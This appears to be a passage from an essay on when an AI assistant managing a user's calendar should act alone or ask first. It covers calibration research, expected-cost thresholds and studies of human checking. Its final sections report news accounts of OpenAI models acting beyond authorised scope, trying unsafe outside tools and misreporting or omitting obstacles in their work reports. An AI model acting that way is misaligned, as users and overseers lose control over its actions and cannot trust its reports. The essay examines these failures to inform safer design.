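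Ranking answers by stated confidence can fail too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on one narrow task, guessing an author's age. For five of them, higher stated confidence either didn't predict a right answer or predicted a wrong one. Some models consistently reported more confidence than others, so the stated confidence depended mostly on which model a person asked. Small models may be even less reliable. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters report nearly full confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. How evenly such a model spreads probability over possible next tokens predicts correctness much better.

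These results show that a model's calibration on one task is poor evidence of its calibration on another, so an operator has to measure it on the kind of case she wants the model to judge. They don't support a general rule that language models are overconfident, or that their confidence is worthless.

### What would a mistake cost?

Even a well-calibrated 95 percent doesn't settle whether the program should act. Let B be the benefit of a right action, C the loss from a wrong one and k the cost of asking. If the program acts without asking and is right with probability p, the expected result is

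pB − (1 − p)C

If it asks first, and the user always gives the right answer, the result is B − k. Acting without asking is better when

pB − (1 − p)C > B − k

and rearranging this gives

(1 − p)(B + C) < k

The left side is the loss the user expects to avoid by asking. The chance of a mistake is 1 − p, and if one happens she suffers a loss C and also misses the benefit B that the right action would have brought.

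Suppose the right reply saves her 10 minutes and a question takes 2. If she can fix a wrong refusal with 10 minutes of apologies, the program should act alone only when p is above 0.90. If the review will settle her team's budget and missing it would mean 90 minutes of extra work for her, p has to be above 0.98. A program that is right 95 percent of the time should send the first refusal and ask about the second, even though it is equally sure of both.

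Sometimes nobody can answer the question, or the answer would cost more than it is worth. The program then has to choose between acting and leaving the invitation alone. If leaving it alone brings neither benefit nor loss, it should act when p is above C/(B + C), which is the threshold for using a model in Vafa and colleagues' study:

| Loss if wrong (C) | Act without asking if p is above | If asking is impossible, act if p is above |
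|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

The operator should refuse the inference if it falls below the figure in the last column. This rule assumes that doing nothing is harmless, which was not true for the doctors who had to give or withhold antibiotics.

Bad calibration matters more as the stakes rise. Suppose the program is right only 95 percent of the time when it reports 99 percent confidence. With C at 10, asking would save the user an average of 0.05 × 20, or 1 minute, which is less than the 2 minutes it takes, so the program should still act. With C at 90, asking would save her an average of 5 minutes, so she loses an average of 3 minutes each time the program acts without asking.

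High thresholds are also hard to verify. A program that is right 94 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of getting 50 invitations in a row right, so a perfect record on 50 cases is weak evidence that a program is right more than 98 percent of the time. A program that is right exactly 98 percent of the time has about the same chance of getting 150 in a row right, so she would need about 150 cases without an error for stronger evidence, and most people don't receive that many invitations to meetings that settle their budget.

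Lowering C is often easier than raising p. The program could save the refusal as a draft, or wait an hour before sending it so that she can cancel. OpenAI gives developers similar advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. It suggests telling the model to make reasonable assumptions that it can reverse, state them and keep working, but to check before doing anything irreversible or destructive.

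A designer can also lower k. OpenAI says that in Codex, its programming tool, GPT-6 Astra can ask a question while continuing with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If this cuts the time lost to a question from 2 minutes to half a minute, the threshold for the ordinary review rises from 0.90 to 0.975. A program should therefore ask more often when questions take less time, at least until the user gets so many that she stops reading them.

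### Does the person who checks catch the mistakes?

The rule assumes that whoever the program asks will answer correctly. That is reasonable when the program asks whether the user wants to go to a meeting, but much less so when someone has to judge whether a system's advice is correct.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured appropriate reliance, meaning how often people followed an AI's advice when it was right and overrode it when it was wrong. Adding written explanations improved this by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of input. But people overrode 40.0 percent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

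People can score better at judging when to follow advice just because they follow more of it. Suppose 80 of 100 pieces of advice are right. Without explanations, people follow 56 of the right ones and override 8 of the 20 wrong ones, so they respond correctly 64 times. If explanations make them more trusting, they might follow 60 of the right ones and override 7 of the wrong ones. The total rises to 67, although they now miss 13 mistakes instead of 12.

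If a checker catches only a share c of the mistakes and never rejects a right answer, the rule becomes

c(1 − p)(B + C) < k

With c at 0.4 and C at 90, the threshold for acting alone falls from 0.98 to 0.95, so a check that misses most mistakes isn't worth two minutes when the system is right 96 percent of the time. The lower threshold doesn't make the system any safer, and an operator with a lot at stake would do better to improve the check.

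It may help to show people the evidence and not just an argument for the answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which explanations supporting an AI's prediction made people rely on it too much, because they believed plausible text without examining it closely. The paper proposes showing such explanations only when a user's trust is low. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI used its explanations somewhat more often, but the correlation was 0.26, which accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in explanation use. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less. We can't tell whether the evidence made people more careful or careful people looked at the evidence.

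Similar past cases are another kind of evidence, and the nearest-neighbour checks already find them. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a test in which participants saw, as an explanation, the two nearest training cases, each with its correct label and the AI's prediction. They could see whether the AI had been wrong about a very similar case. But the participants were language models told to pretend to be people, so the test is poor evidence of what people would do.

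Similar cases might help the user with her invitation. If the program showed her two Friday meetings that she declined in April and May, she might remember that she was teaching then and notice that the reason no longer applies. A written explanation that she usually declines late Friday meetings would be true and convincing, but less likely to remind her of the class. But Allen and Brooks's volunteers made mistakes because new animals looked like old ones, and showing people a misleading similar case might cause the same mistake. To find out, researchers would need to measure separately how often people accept right answers and how often they reject wrong ones, with and without similar cases.

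### Knowing what she wants and being allowed to act on it

Suppose the program is certain, and right, that the user would decline the budget review. It still shouldn't send the refusal if she has told it to leave budget invitations to her. She may want to know who is inviting her, or to keep the decision for no particular reason.

The rule could account for permission by treating an unauthorised action as a very large loss. This gives the right result in many cases, but a high enough p would still justify the action, and being sure of what someone wants is not the same as having her permission. Her permission also covers only what is hers to decide. The program may correctly infer that she would like to know whether her director is going, but this doesn't entitle it to look through the director's private calendar.

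OpenAI ran into this problem with a much more capable system, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was meant to handle complex tasks with less human help. It dropped the planned release in September 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model had trouble with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. It also sometimes misreported what it had or had not done.

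In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, describes a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness" (giving up when a task becomes difficult). The unreleased model had improved on laziness but was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at staying within scope. OpenAI had earlier reported that Astra was better at staying within scope than GPT-5.6 Sol, so this behavior did not simply improve or worsen as ability improved. These are OpenAI's accounts of its own tests, and the news reports don't include how often the model overstepped.

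A secretary learns from experience what his employer is happy for him to do without asking, and a program could try to do the same. But it would infer her permission from the same record as her preferences, so it could get both wrong together. If it has wrongly learned that she never wants late Friday meetings, it will probably also infer that she wouldn't mind if it declined one. It is safer for her to state what it may do, and to give it an account that can draft replies to budget invitations but can't send them.

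She also depends on the program to report honestly what it did. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that, according to OpenAI's safety report, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI is investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). If a scheduling program reports that it has dealt with Friday's invitations but not that it couldn't open the agenda, the user has no reason to look at the refusal again.
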